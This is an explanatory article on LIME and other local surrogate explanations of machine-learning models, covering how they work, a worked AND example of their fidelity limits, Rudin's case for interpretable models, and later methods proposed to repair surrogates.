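# Local surrogate explanations of machine-learning models: the fidelity objection and the alternatives

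## How a local surrogate explains one prediction

A local surrogate explanation uses a simple model to explain a single prediction of a complex machine-learning model. An analyst fits the simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the complex model's outputs on inputs that resemble the one in question. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for text and image classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A version for tabular data came later. Critics object that the simple model can misdescribe the complex one even close to the input whose prediction it is supposed to explain.

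LIME treats the complex model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs even if its code and weights are public. The explanation is also post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes it after training. These two properties account for much of LIME's appeal, because they let the same explainer work on a random forest and on whatever model later replaces it.

LIME returns a feature attribution, which is a number for each input feature that gives its part in the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive numbers, the absence of fatigue gets a negative one, and a doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge. Any such number needs a baseline, the reference input (or distribution of inputs) against which the method measures a feature's effect. An attribution of 0.3 for headache means little unless the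 reader knows the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists some common choices, including an input of all zeros, the population average and a blurred copy of the image.

### From one input to a list of weights

LIME first converts the input into binary features. For text, each distinct word has a feature that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For images, the features represent the presence or absence of superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, because changing a single pixel would rarely change a prediction. For tables, the software divides each numerical column into quartiles of the training data, and a feature is 1 when the column's value falls in the same quartile as the explained input's value. The black-box model itself may use word embeddings or raw colour channels, but LIME uses binary features so that people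 can understand the explanation. These features limit what an explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which cannot be explained by the presence or absence of patches.

LIME also has to define what it means for a feature to be "off". It can delete a word, but it has to replace a patch of a photograph or a loan applicant's age with something else, and that substitute serves as the baseline. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert et al., 2020) classifies explanation methods partly by how they remove features. For images, LIME substitutes a default value, such as grey. For tables, it draws substitutes from a replacement distribution.

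The next step is to make perturbations, which are copies of the explained input with some of the switches off. Text LIME randomly picks how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, 2020). Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a deep decision tree rates as spam with probability 0.99. One perturbation of it is "Christmas Song visit my ;)".

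Perturbing tabular data is more complicated. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each column, the software picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It treats the columns independently, so columns that are correlated in the data are not correlated in the perturbations. It also draws from the whole range of the training data rather than from around the explained input, so only the weighting step makes the explanation local. The LIME software's documentation gives defaults of 5,000 perturbations for a table and 1,000 for an image.

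LIME then runs every perturbation through the black-box model and records the output, which for a classifier is the probability of one class. In Molnar's example, this probability is 0.99 for the copies that keep "channel!" and 0.17 for the copies without it.

Perturbations that resemble the explained input should count for more, and an exponential kernel sets how much more:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

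Here $x$ is the input being explained, $z$ is a perturbed copy of it, $D$ is a distance between them, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. An unchanged copy of $x$ has weight 1.

LIME's default widths are larger than the word "local" suggests. At the default width in text LIME, a document that has lost half of its distinct words still has about half the weight of the intact one. For tables, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and the distance depends only on how many columns have changed bin. A perturbation that shares no bin with the explained input therefore still has a weight of about 0.41. (These figures include the factor of 2 that the software puts in front of the squared width.) Molnar asks, "And where does the 0.75 even come from?" and concludes that there is no good way to find the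 best width, so one can only try several and see whether the explanations make sense.

With outputs and weights in hand, LIME fits the surrogate. The 2016 objective, with the squared-error loss that Ribeiro and colleagues use, is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black-box model, $g$ a candidate surrogate from a permitted family $G$, and $z'$ the on/off version of the perturbation $z$. The sum is a weighted squared error: it is small when the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on heavily weighted perturbations. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues make it a hard cap, infinite once more than $K$ features have non-zero weights. Solving that exactly is intractable, so they first choose $K$ features with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients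 to zero, and then fit the chosen ones by least squares.

The software differs a little from the 2016 formula. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly, though Garreau and von Luxburg find the result indistinguishable from ordinary least squares at the default settings. It also fits an intercept, a constant term that the formula leaves out.

The last step is to read off the surrogate's coefficients. For the YouTube comment, "channel!" gets a large positive coefficient and the other words shown get zero. For tabular data, the output attaches a weight to a range of a feature's values, so a user learns, for example, that a value between 1.5 and 7.8 pushed the prediction up.

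Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, under a wide kernel and given enough perturbations, a table column's coefficient approaches $p/(p-1)$ times a difference: the model's mean output over perturbations that share the explained input's bin in that column, minus its mean output over all perturbations. Here $p$ is the number of bins. Both averages include perturbations far from the explained input, so the coefficient is not the model's slope at that input.

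### What counts as a good fit

Ribeiro and colleagues named two essential criteria for an explanation. People must be able to understand it, and it must have local fidelity, which means that it must match the model's behaviour near the explained input. They acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation, so they proposed estimating the fit on the perturbations and showing users the estimate. They did not think the problem was common, because linear explanations had worked well in their experiments, where LIME recovered over 90 per cent of the features that two transparent models used.

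"Vicinity" is doing a lot of work in that definition. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes it explicit by measuring disagreement as

$$D_{\mu}(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[(g(X) - f(X))^2\right]$$

the average squared gap between surrogate and model over inputs drawn from a stated distribution $\mu$. That distribution is the neighbourhood, and it need not be the one that supplied the perturbations for the fit. Change $\mu$ and the same surrogate gets a different score. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for instance, takes the square root of the average squared gap over 50,000 fresh samples within a fixed radius. The LIME software returns R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, on the weighted perturbations it has just used for fitting. It returns the surrogate's prediction at the explained input as well,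 and a user can compare that with the model's actual output there. A claim of "high local fidelity" with no neighbourhood attached is therefore incomplete.

Global fidelity is agreement between the surrogate and the model over the model's whole range of inputs. A feature can matter a great deal overall and not at all for one patient, so a surrogate with good local fidelity may be useless elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. That is true if the agreement is perfect, but not if it is only good on average. As Burger points out, the overall error is a weighted average of regional errors, so the error in a small region barely affects it. For the same reason, a surrogate can fit a broad "local" neighbourhood well on average and still fit poorly in the small patch at its centre.

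An explanation is stable if it stays the same when somebody reruns the procedure or changes the input very slightly. (*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses "stability" only for reruns and "local regularity" for neighbouring inputs.) Stability is separate from fidelity, and one of Burger's experiments shows that an explanation can change while its fidelity stays the same. Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogate to a random forest trained on census data, then fitted it again on a second draw of perturbations from the same local pool. The average disagreement with the forest on held-out neighbours was 0.00642 both times, but the top-ranked feature changed for 8 per cent of the 250 explained inputs. Conversely, a procedure that returned the same list of features for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless as an explanation.

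Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the model, even where the model is wrong about the world. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a faithful explanation highlights the snow.

Faithfulness is a broader term than local fidelity and applies to any explanation, including rules and written rationales as well as attributions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt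 it. Local fidelity is easier to check than faithfulness because it only requires comparing the surrogate's outputs with the model's. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validation as an open problem.

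### A worked example: two features and an AND

Linear surrogates do well on linear models. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) show that when the model is linear in the pixels, the surrogate's prediction at the explained input converges to the model's own. Problems arise when features interact, and even the smallest interaction is enough to show them.

For example, a model might have two on/off features, A and B, and output 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The input being explained has both on. There are only four possible inputs, so the surrogate can be fitted to all of them without sampling noise. Its prediction is an intercept, plus a coefficient for A if A is on, plus a coefficient for B if B is on.

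When all four combinations have equal weight, least squares gives an intercept of −0.25 and a coefficient of 0.5 for each feature. Halving the weight for each feature switched off gives the explained input a weight of 1, the two combinations with one feature off 0.5 each, and the combination with both off 0.25. The intercept then falls to −0.444 and each coefficient rises to 0.667.

| A | B | Model's output | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, halving weights |
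|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 0.75 | 0.889 |
| on | off | 0 | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| off | on | 0 | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| off | off | 0 | −0.25 | −0.444 |

The halving weights improve the surrogate's fit, but a good fit score can still accompany a wrong reading of what the user most wants to know, which is how the output changes when a feature is removed. The prediction at the explained input is closer to 1, and the weighted R-squared rises from 0.667 to 0.8, which many analysts would accept without further checks. A user would naturally read A's coefficient of 0.667 to mean that switching A off lowers the output by about two thirds. In fact, it lowers the output from 1 to 0, and switching off B alone does the same. Once A is off, switching B off changes nothing, although the surrogate still predicts a drop of 0.667.

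The two fits used the same model and differed only in the neighbourhood. In general, if each feature switched off multiplies the weight by $r$, each coefficient is $1/(1+r)$ and R-squared is $2/(2+r)$. As $r$ shrinks towards zero, both coefficients approach 1, which is right for flipping either switch alone but badly wrong for flipping both, where the surrogate's prediction approaches −1. A very narrow kernel also has a practical drawback, because Garreau and von Luxburg's bound on the number of perturbations that guarantees stable coefficients grows steeply as the width falls.

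The coefficients are smaller for the same AND on a two-column table, where the output is 1 only when both columns fall in the explained input's bins. With four bins per column, a random perturbation leaves a given column in the explained input's bin only a quarter of the time. Under the software's default kernel width, each coefficient is about 0.34, and the surrogate predicts 0.57 at the explained input, where the model's output is 1. The same model and input have now produced coefficients of 0.34, 0.5 and 0.667, each correct for its own least-squares problem.

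Real models also behave this way. Mardaoui and Garreau plot the coefficient of the word "came" in one text explanation against the kernel width. The coefficient is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so a user would conclude that the word counted against the prediction or in favour of it depending on a setting that few users change.

The surrogate does pick out the right features in the AND and ranks them equally. Mardaoui and Garreau, who derive LIME's coefficients for an AND over any number of words, count it in LIME's favour that words in the AND get large positive coefficients and all other words get values near zero. As the AND gets longer, the surrogate still picks out the right words, but their coefficients fall further below the effect of deleting one. For a long document and a wide kernel, the formula gives roughly 0.5 for each word of a two-word AND, the same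 as in the equal-weights fit above. It gives about 0.14 for each word of a five-word AND, though deleting any one of the five still changes the output from 1 to 0.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, included AND in a benchmark of small hand-made networks whose expected attributions could be worked out in advance. LIME with plain linear regression had no measurable error on a model that just added up its weighted inputs, but its mean squared error on AND was 0.064. Across the benchmark, methods that use linear surrogates tended to do worse on strongly non-linear models.

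Nobody disputes this arithmetic, and Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated the general point in 2016. The field is divided over how to respond to the misfit. Some would repair the surrogate with better perturbations, a better-chosen kernel or a family of models richer than straight lines. Others would replace it with a method with guarantees, or with a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. A third option is to accept the misfit, on the grounds that users often need only a rough indication of the right two features.

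## The case against approximate explanations

One response to surrogates' imperfect fidelity is to stop using them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a prediction can affect someone's liberty or health, people should use a model they can interpret directly instead of a black box with a separate explanation.

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." If a simple surrogate matched the black box on every input, people could use the surrogate instead. They keep the black box because they know of no simple model that does the same job, so any simple model they use to explain it must disagree with it somewhere.

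A surrogate's errors would matter less if users knew where they occurred. Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and users cannot tell which, they have no grounds for trusting any particular one. They then have no grounds for trusting the black box either, because the explanations were supposed to provide those grounds.

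How much harm inaccurate explanations do depends on their use. A developer who reads fifty explanations to find a bug can tolerate five bad ones, but a defendant gets only one explanation. Rudin objects that a developer with a surrogate has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But Rudin also describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of equipment, and concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

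A surrogate can also match the black box's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is recidivism software, which predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce many of their predictions.

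Suppose a model predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and that 90 per cent of one racial group and 10 per cent of another, equally large group meet this condition. A surrogate that uses only race, and predicts an arrest for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. If the figures were 100 and 0 per cent, it would always agree. A judge who read the surrogate as an explanation would conclude that the model uses race, even though race is not one of its inputs.

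Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If a straight line captures only part of age's effect, a race term can absorb some of the rest.

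The example does not carry over directly to LIME, because LIME perturbs a table's columns independently. It changes race without changing age or prior offences, so a model that ignores race gives the same output, and race gets a coefficient near zero. But perturbing columns independently also produces many rows that resemble no real person, such as a 19-year-old with twenty prior offences.

Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Even an accurate surrogate may leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky. Such maps highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's output. The maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they don't show why the network would choose one label over the other.

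### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin's alternative is a model whose form people can follow. The explanation $E$ of such a model $f$ is the model itself, so there is no fidelity gap to measure. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write this relation as $E(f) = f$.

One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, has similar error rates on the same data. Using so many factors is also a risk, because if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, most forms will contain at least one error.

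A sparse scoring system adds up whole-number points for a handful of features. Rudin reproduces one that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and adds points for various kinds of prior arrest. Someone released at 22 with no prior arrests scores 1, which corresponds to a risk of 50 per cent, while someone released at 45 with none scores −1, which corresponds to 11.9 per cent. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

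Doctors have built scoring systems by hand for decades, but Rudin wants algorithms to find the best ones. For rule lists and small decision trees, the problem is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \left( \text{share of training cases misclassified by } f \; + \; \lambda \times \text{size}(f) \right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the permitted family of models and size is the number of rules or leaves. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search is hard in general, though CORELS found the provably best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

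Additive models allow more flexibility. They have the form

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_i$ is a curve for one feature, and $g$ converts the prediction $y$ to a scale on which the terms add up. An analyst can plot every curve, and can explain a prediction by reading one value off each. Many versions also include terms for pairs of features.

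Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives an example of a model with three such pair terms that predicts whether a passenger survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. For one passenger who died, the constant is −0.010 and the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The constant and terms add up to about −1.92 on the log-odds scale, which is a 13 per cent chance of survival. The second term accounts for nearly all of that total. These numbers are the calculation that produced the prediction, whereas LIME's coefficients estimate what a model does.

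An exact explanation can still be hard to understand. Koike points out that the most accurate additive models tend to have pair terms with irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations, which a practitioner cannot meaningfully check against what is known about the subject. BAM therefore restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Many people accept black boxes because they believe simpler models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of medical measurements. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin's team tried on a fixed data set differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by interpreting the results and fixing the data. In 2018, the company FICO ran a credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box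 and then explain it. An additive model predicted as well as a black box.

Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit a finite data set about equally well. If this set of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. That is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that every problem has one.

Recent results on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Koike tested models on six data sets. On the three classification tasks, logistic regression came within about 0.02 of the best additive model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On bike rentals, where features interact strongly, the typical error was 142 for linear regression, 100 for an additive model with single-feature curves and 49 for the same method with pairs of features. A linear model would have been a poor choice there, but the additive model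 with pairs was still readable.

*XNNTab* (2025) compares an interpretable neural network more directly with black boxes. The network matched XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on two data sets and fell slightly below it on three. It also beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets, which suggests that those models give up some accuracy. *BAM* and *XNNTab* come from the developers of the models they promote, and Rudin warns that developers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

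The largest recent study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular data sets. It compared them only with one another, so it cannot settle whether interpretable models are generally less accurate than black-box models. For classification it found no stable ranking, so an analyst has to try several methods. It cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

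*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. It adds that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on such data, so an additive model that matches a neural network may still be less accurate than the best black box. On this evidence, choosing an interpretable model for tabular data usually loses little accuracy and sometimes none, and an organisation can measure the loss before choosing. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

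Images are harder, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a label. These were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. *SIDE* (2025) reports high performance for a model of this type on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, though it requires complex, multi-stage training.

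The proposal has much less to offer for language, because no scoring system or short rule list can translate a paragraph. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts Rudin's point for many uses but thinks there seems to be a trade-off in translation and visual recognition. People who are going to use a black box anyway still have to decide whether an approximate explanation is better than none.

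### Wrong somewhere, right here

Rudin's first premise is about the whole range of inputs, but a local surrogate only has to match the model near one input, and it can do that perfectly without making the black box redundant. A random forest, for example, gives the same output throughout a small region around almost any input, so a constant matches it perfectly there but couldn't replace the forest. Nobody would learn much from that constant, since it gives every feature a weight of zero. A useful surrogate has to cover a wider area, where it may be wrong.

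Rudin's objection that users can't tell which tenth of the explanations are wrong is also weaker for local surrogates, because a user can test each one against the black box before relying on it. The objection still applies to explanations that nobody has checked.

Some philosophers go further and argue that an explanation can help people understand even if it is wrong in the cases where they use it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that strictly true explanations are impossible for many machine-learning models, and that approximate models are the best way to understand them. Fleisher develops the idea through idealisation, the deliberate misrepresentation of something in a scientific model. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature by treating gas molecules as if they did not interact. They do, but students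 who learn the law still understand something about gases.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute a different function from the black box and match it imperfectly, but denies that this means they provide little understanding. On this view, LIME's distortions serve the same purposes as those in the gas law. They make the model simple enough to grasp, indicate what makes little difference (as when LIME greys out most of a photograph), and focus attention on the patterns people care about. A loan applicant, for example, would rather know the effect of a small change in income than that of an enormous change in debt.

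*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that interpretable models are simplifications too, because they approximate the world. That is true, but a rejected applicant wants to know the reasons for the decision. If a scoring system made the decision, its points are the actual reasons, even if they describe the applicant's finances crudely. If a black box made it, a surrogate may get the reasons wrong.

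### Whether LIME's users know its limits

Idealisations can also fail. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch pollution model that let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The shortcut saved computation, but it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers had to remove it. The gas law succeeds because it distorts only what makes little difference at low pressure and high temperature, and because its users generally know this. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, similarly argue that someone who relies on an approximation must know where it is accurate, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. They found that the field generally avoided working this out.

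LIME as ordinarily used does not meet the condition. Its standard chart shows features, weights and predicted probabilities, but not the kernel width, the region over which the surrogate holds, or what LIME substituted for the features it switched off. The choice of substitute can change the explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that comparing a photograph with an all-grey image makes the photograph's grey pixels appear to have no effect. Fleisher says that LIME indicates when no decent fit is possible, but the user has to look up the fit score and interpret it, and the AND example showed that a good score can accompany a misleading surrogate.

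Fleisher's point about small changes does not hold for tabular data at the default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg's result implies that the coefficient for income describes the applicant's whole income bracket, not the effect of a small raise.

The claim about flagging is easier to test. Under a rule Sullivan proposes, called elimination, removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant should leave the black box's decision unchanged. LIME passes on the AND example, because only features that the model ignores would get weights near zero. It can fail on a model that outputs 1 when A and B are both on or both off, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations have equal weight, the surrogate gives A and B coefficients of zero. But when both are on, switching off either one changes the output from 1 to 0.

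Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this rule, but anyone who can query the model can try it on a single prediction by switching off the low-weight features, one at a time and then in groups. A developer could do this in minutes. Loan applicants usually cannot query the model, so they depend on the lender to run the check and disclose the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues want lenders and others who provide approximations to tell the people affected what range of cases each one covers, why they chose that range and how reliable the approximation is.

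## The case for keeping surrogates and repairing them

Since 2016, many researchers have treated LIME's poor fit to the black-box model as a flaw in how the surrogate is built, which they can find and reduce. Building a surrogate requires only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can build one for a model whose code is secret. Anyone who can query the model can also measure the surrogate's fit by comparing the two models' outputs on fresh perturbations. If the fit is poor, the analyst can change the number of perturbations, their location, the kernel width or the type of surrogate, and measure again.

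Ribeiro and colleagues themselves suggested a similar approach, using the estimated fit to choose a suitable family of surrogates for each dataset, but left it for future work.

### An easy first test

Part of the evidence for linear surrogates comes from a test on models whose deciding words were known. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. No prediction could depend on more than ten words. LIME, working only from the models' outputs, returned ten words for each review. On average, these included over 90 per cent of the words the model had used, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which greedily removed words one at a time, did poorly on the decision trees because removing a single word often left the prediction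 unchanged.

LIME can therefore find the right features, at least in simple models. But the test measured only recall, the share of the words the model used that appeared in LIME's list, and ignored the words' weights. On the AND example, LIME would get perfect recall even though its coefficients are misleading. The models and the explanations also both used the presence or absence of words as features. A deep network may depend slightly on every word and heavily on certain combinations, and then there is no list of ten words to recover.

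LIME did worse in later tests. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, repeated the exercise on tabular data. LIME recovered 88 per cent of the features that a logistic regression used on diabetes records, but only 52 per cent on COMPAS records. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* made the black box more complex by adding hidden layers to a neural network. With three or more hidden layers, the R-squared of a linear surrogate often fell below 0.2. The size of that drop is uncertain, because plain LIME never scored that low in the paper's main comparison, which used a network with four hidden layers.

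### Explanations that change between runs

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same input produce different coefficients. Drawing more perturbations reduces the random error, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Stabilized-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang proposed in 2021, keeps drawing perturbations until a statistical test indicates that another batch would probably select the same features.

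Bayesian versions of LIME report the uncertainty in each coefficient instead of removing it. They start with a prior distribution for each coefficient and update it using the perturbations, which gives a range of plausible values. A doctor might then see a weight of 0.3 for headache with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, and know not to read much into sneezing's higher weight of 0.35. An analyst can build existing knowledge into the prior, though a wrong prior will bias the explanation.

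These intervals account for sampling error but not for the error from approximating the model with a straight line. In the AND example, enough perturbations would narrow the interval for A's coefficient tightly around 0.667, but switching A off would still lower the output by 1.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compared the stability of ten earlier variants on eight tabular datasets. It measured stability by the cosine similarity between the coefficients from repeated runs, where 1 means that the features keep the same relative weights. Plain LIME scored at least 0.98 on every dataset, so by this measure there was little instability to repair. A Bayesian version scored lower, between 0.91 and 0.95. However, cosine similarity can stay close to 1 when two features with similar weights at the top of the ranking swap places, so these scores are compatible with the ranking changes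 Burger found.

The same comparison includes DLIME, a variant with no randomness. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to the real records in the explained input's cluster. DLIME's stability was 1, the maximum, on all eight datasets, but it matched the black box less well than plain LIME on four of them.

### Perturbations in the wrong place

Tabular LIME draws perturbations from the whole range of the training data, so a small neighbourhood gives nearly all of them tiny weights and wastes most of the queries. The tiny weights also shrink the squared-error term, and the penalty on coefficient size in LIME's software can then dominate the fit and pull the coefficients towards zero. GLIME, which Tan, Tian and Li introduced in 2023, avoids both problems by building the kernel into the sampling distribution. More perturbations land near the explained input, and all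 of them count equally.

LEMON, which Collaris and colleagues published in the same year, does this by sampling from a ball around the input. It picks a random direction, then a random distance $r$ that is no greater than the radius of the ball. The probability density of each distance is proportional to

$$K(r) \times r^{\,n-1}$$

where $K$ is the kernel and $n$ is the number of columns. The second factor reflects how much more space there is farther out. With ten columns, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, so without this factor the samples would crowd around the centre.

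LEMON's surrogate is still linear, but its errors are much smaller than LIME's. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested both on five tabular datasets with three black boxes: naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), a random forest and a neural network. Across six kernel widths, LEMON's typical error was 47 per cent lower on average. The paper scored both methods on the same neighbourhood, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

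Other researchers think sampling close to the input is itself a mistake. If an applicant is far from the point where the model's decision would change, nearly all the perturbations get the same label. A surrogate can match those labels without capturing what would change the decision. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead look for the nearby part of the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different labels.

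ABLE makes 150 slightly altered copies of the input being explained. It then runs an adversarial attack on each copy, searching for the smallest change that flips the model's label. A second attack starts from the flipped copy and changes it just enough to restore the original label. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. ABLE fits a logistic regression to all 150 pairs and uses the regression's coefficients as the explanation.

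Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six tabular datasets, with three kinds of neural network for each. They explained 100 inputs per dataset and repeated this with ten random seeds. The best version of ABLE had an average R-squared of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. The gap was widest for one network that predicted forest cover types, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026. But LIME beat every version of ABLE on one of the networks trained on census data.

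These averages overstate how well ABLE works for users who can only query the model. The experiment scored each method on samples from that method's own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was a small region around the input, where a good score may be easier to get. The three best versions of ABLE also use the model's gradients, which an outside auditor would not have. The version that uses only queries averaged 0.831 and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

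ABLE and LIME also describe different things. ABLE's coefficients indicate which features matter at the nearest point where the decision would flip. A rejected applicant may well want to know that, but it may not match how the model's output responds to a small change in the applicant's current income.

The evidence on GLIME is inconsistent. It had the same average R-squared as LIME in the experiments by Khadka and colleagues, but it beat LIME on all eight datasets in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. On breast cancer data, GLIME scores 0.825 in the second paper and between 0.236 and 0.501 in the first, depending on the network. Differences in the networks and neighbourhoods could explain this, but an analyst choosing a method cannot tell which result to expect.

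### When a narrower kernel makes things worse

Gaudel and colleagues found that narrowing LIME's kernel can make its linear surrogate less faithful, although it should do the reverse for a smooth model, which is nearly linear over a small enough region. When they used a kernel width of 0.1 to explain a random forest trained on wine data, every coefficient was zero. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

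The zeros arise because a very narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to the explained input, and nobody can estimate a slope from one point. At a width of 0.1, LIME's formula gives a perturbation at distance 1 a weight of $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. With images, LIME cannot fix this by drawing closer perturbations, because even the closest one is missing a whole patch.

Smoothed LIME allows each feature to be partly removed, whereas LIME either keeps it or removes it entirely. (It is a different method from Stabilized-LIME, though both are called S-LIME.) Setting a patch of a photograph to 0.9, for example, mixes 90 per cent of the original with 10 per cent black. The method draws every setting at random between $1-\sigma$ and 1, where $\sigma$ is the width, and weights all perturbations equally. A smaller width therefore moves the perturbations closer to the original input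 instead of discarding them. As the width approaches zero, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, which is the rate at which its output changes as each setting changes.

Smoothed LIME raised the average R-squared from 0.55 to 0.84 for an image classifier, and from 0.31 to 0.79 for a small neural network trained on COMPAS records. These gains are partly a result of the test setup, because each method used its own best width and almost any smooth model is close to linear in a tiny neighbourhood. The feature-recovery results are more convincing because they do not depend on a neighbourhood. Smoothed LIME found all of the features used by the COMPAS logistic regression, compared with 52 per cent for LIME.

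Smoothed LIME did little to improve explanations of tree-based models. A random forest's output is flat around almost any input, so its gradient is usually zero. Both methods had an R-squared of 0.30 for the forest trained on COMPAS records. Smoothed LIME does not work for text either, because a word cannot be changed by a fractional amount.

No single default width would suit every input. For three inputs to the same deep network, the best widths differed by a factor of 200. But Gaudel and colleagues found that, on models where the right features were known, R-squared peaked at about the width that best recovered those features. This supports using R-squared to tune a surrogate's width, at least for the models they tested.

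### Surrogates that are not straight lines

Even with better sampling, a linear surrogate cannot exactly fit a model that computes "A AND B", but a decision tree can, with one split on A and another on B. *LIMEtree* (2020) uses decision trees as surrogates and fits a single tree to the model's outputs for several classes at once. LIME explains each class separately, so its explanations for "husky" and "wolf" can conflict.

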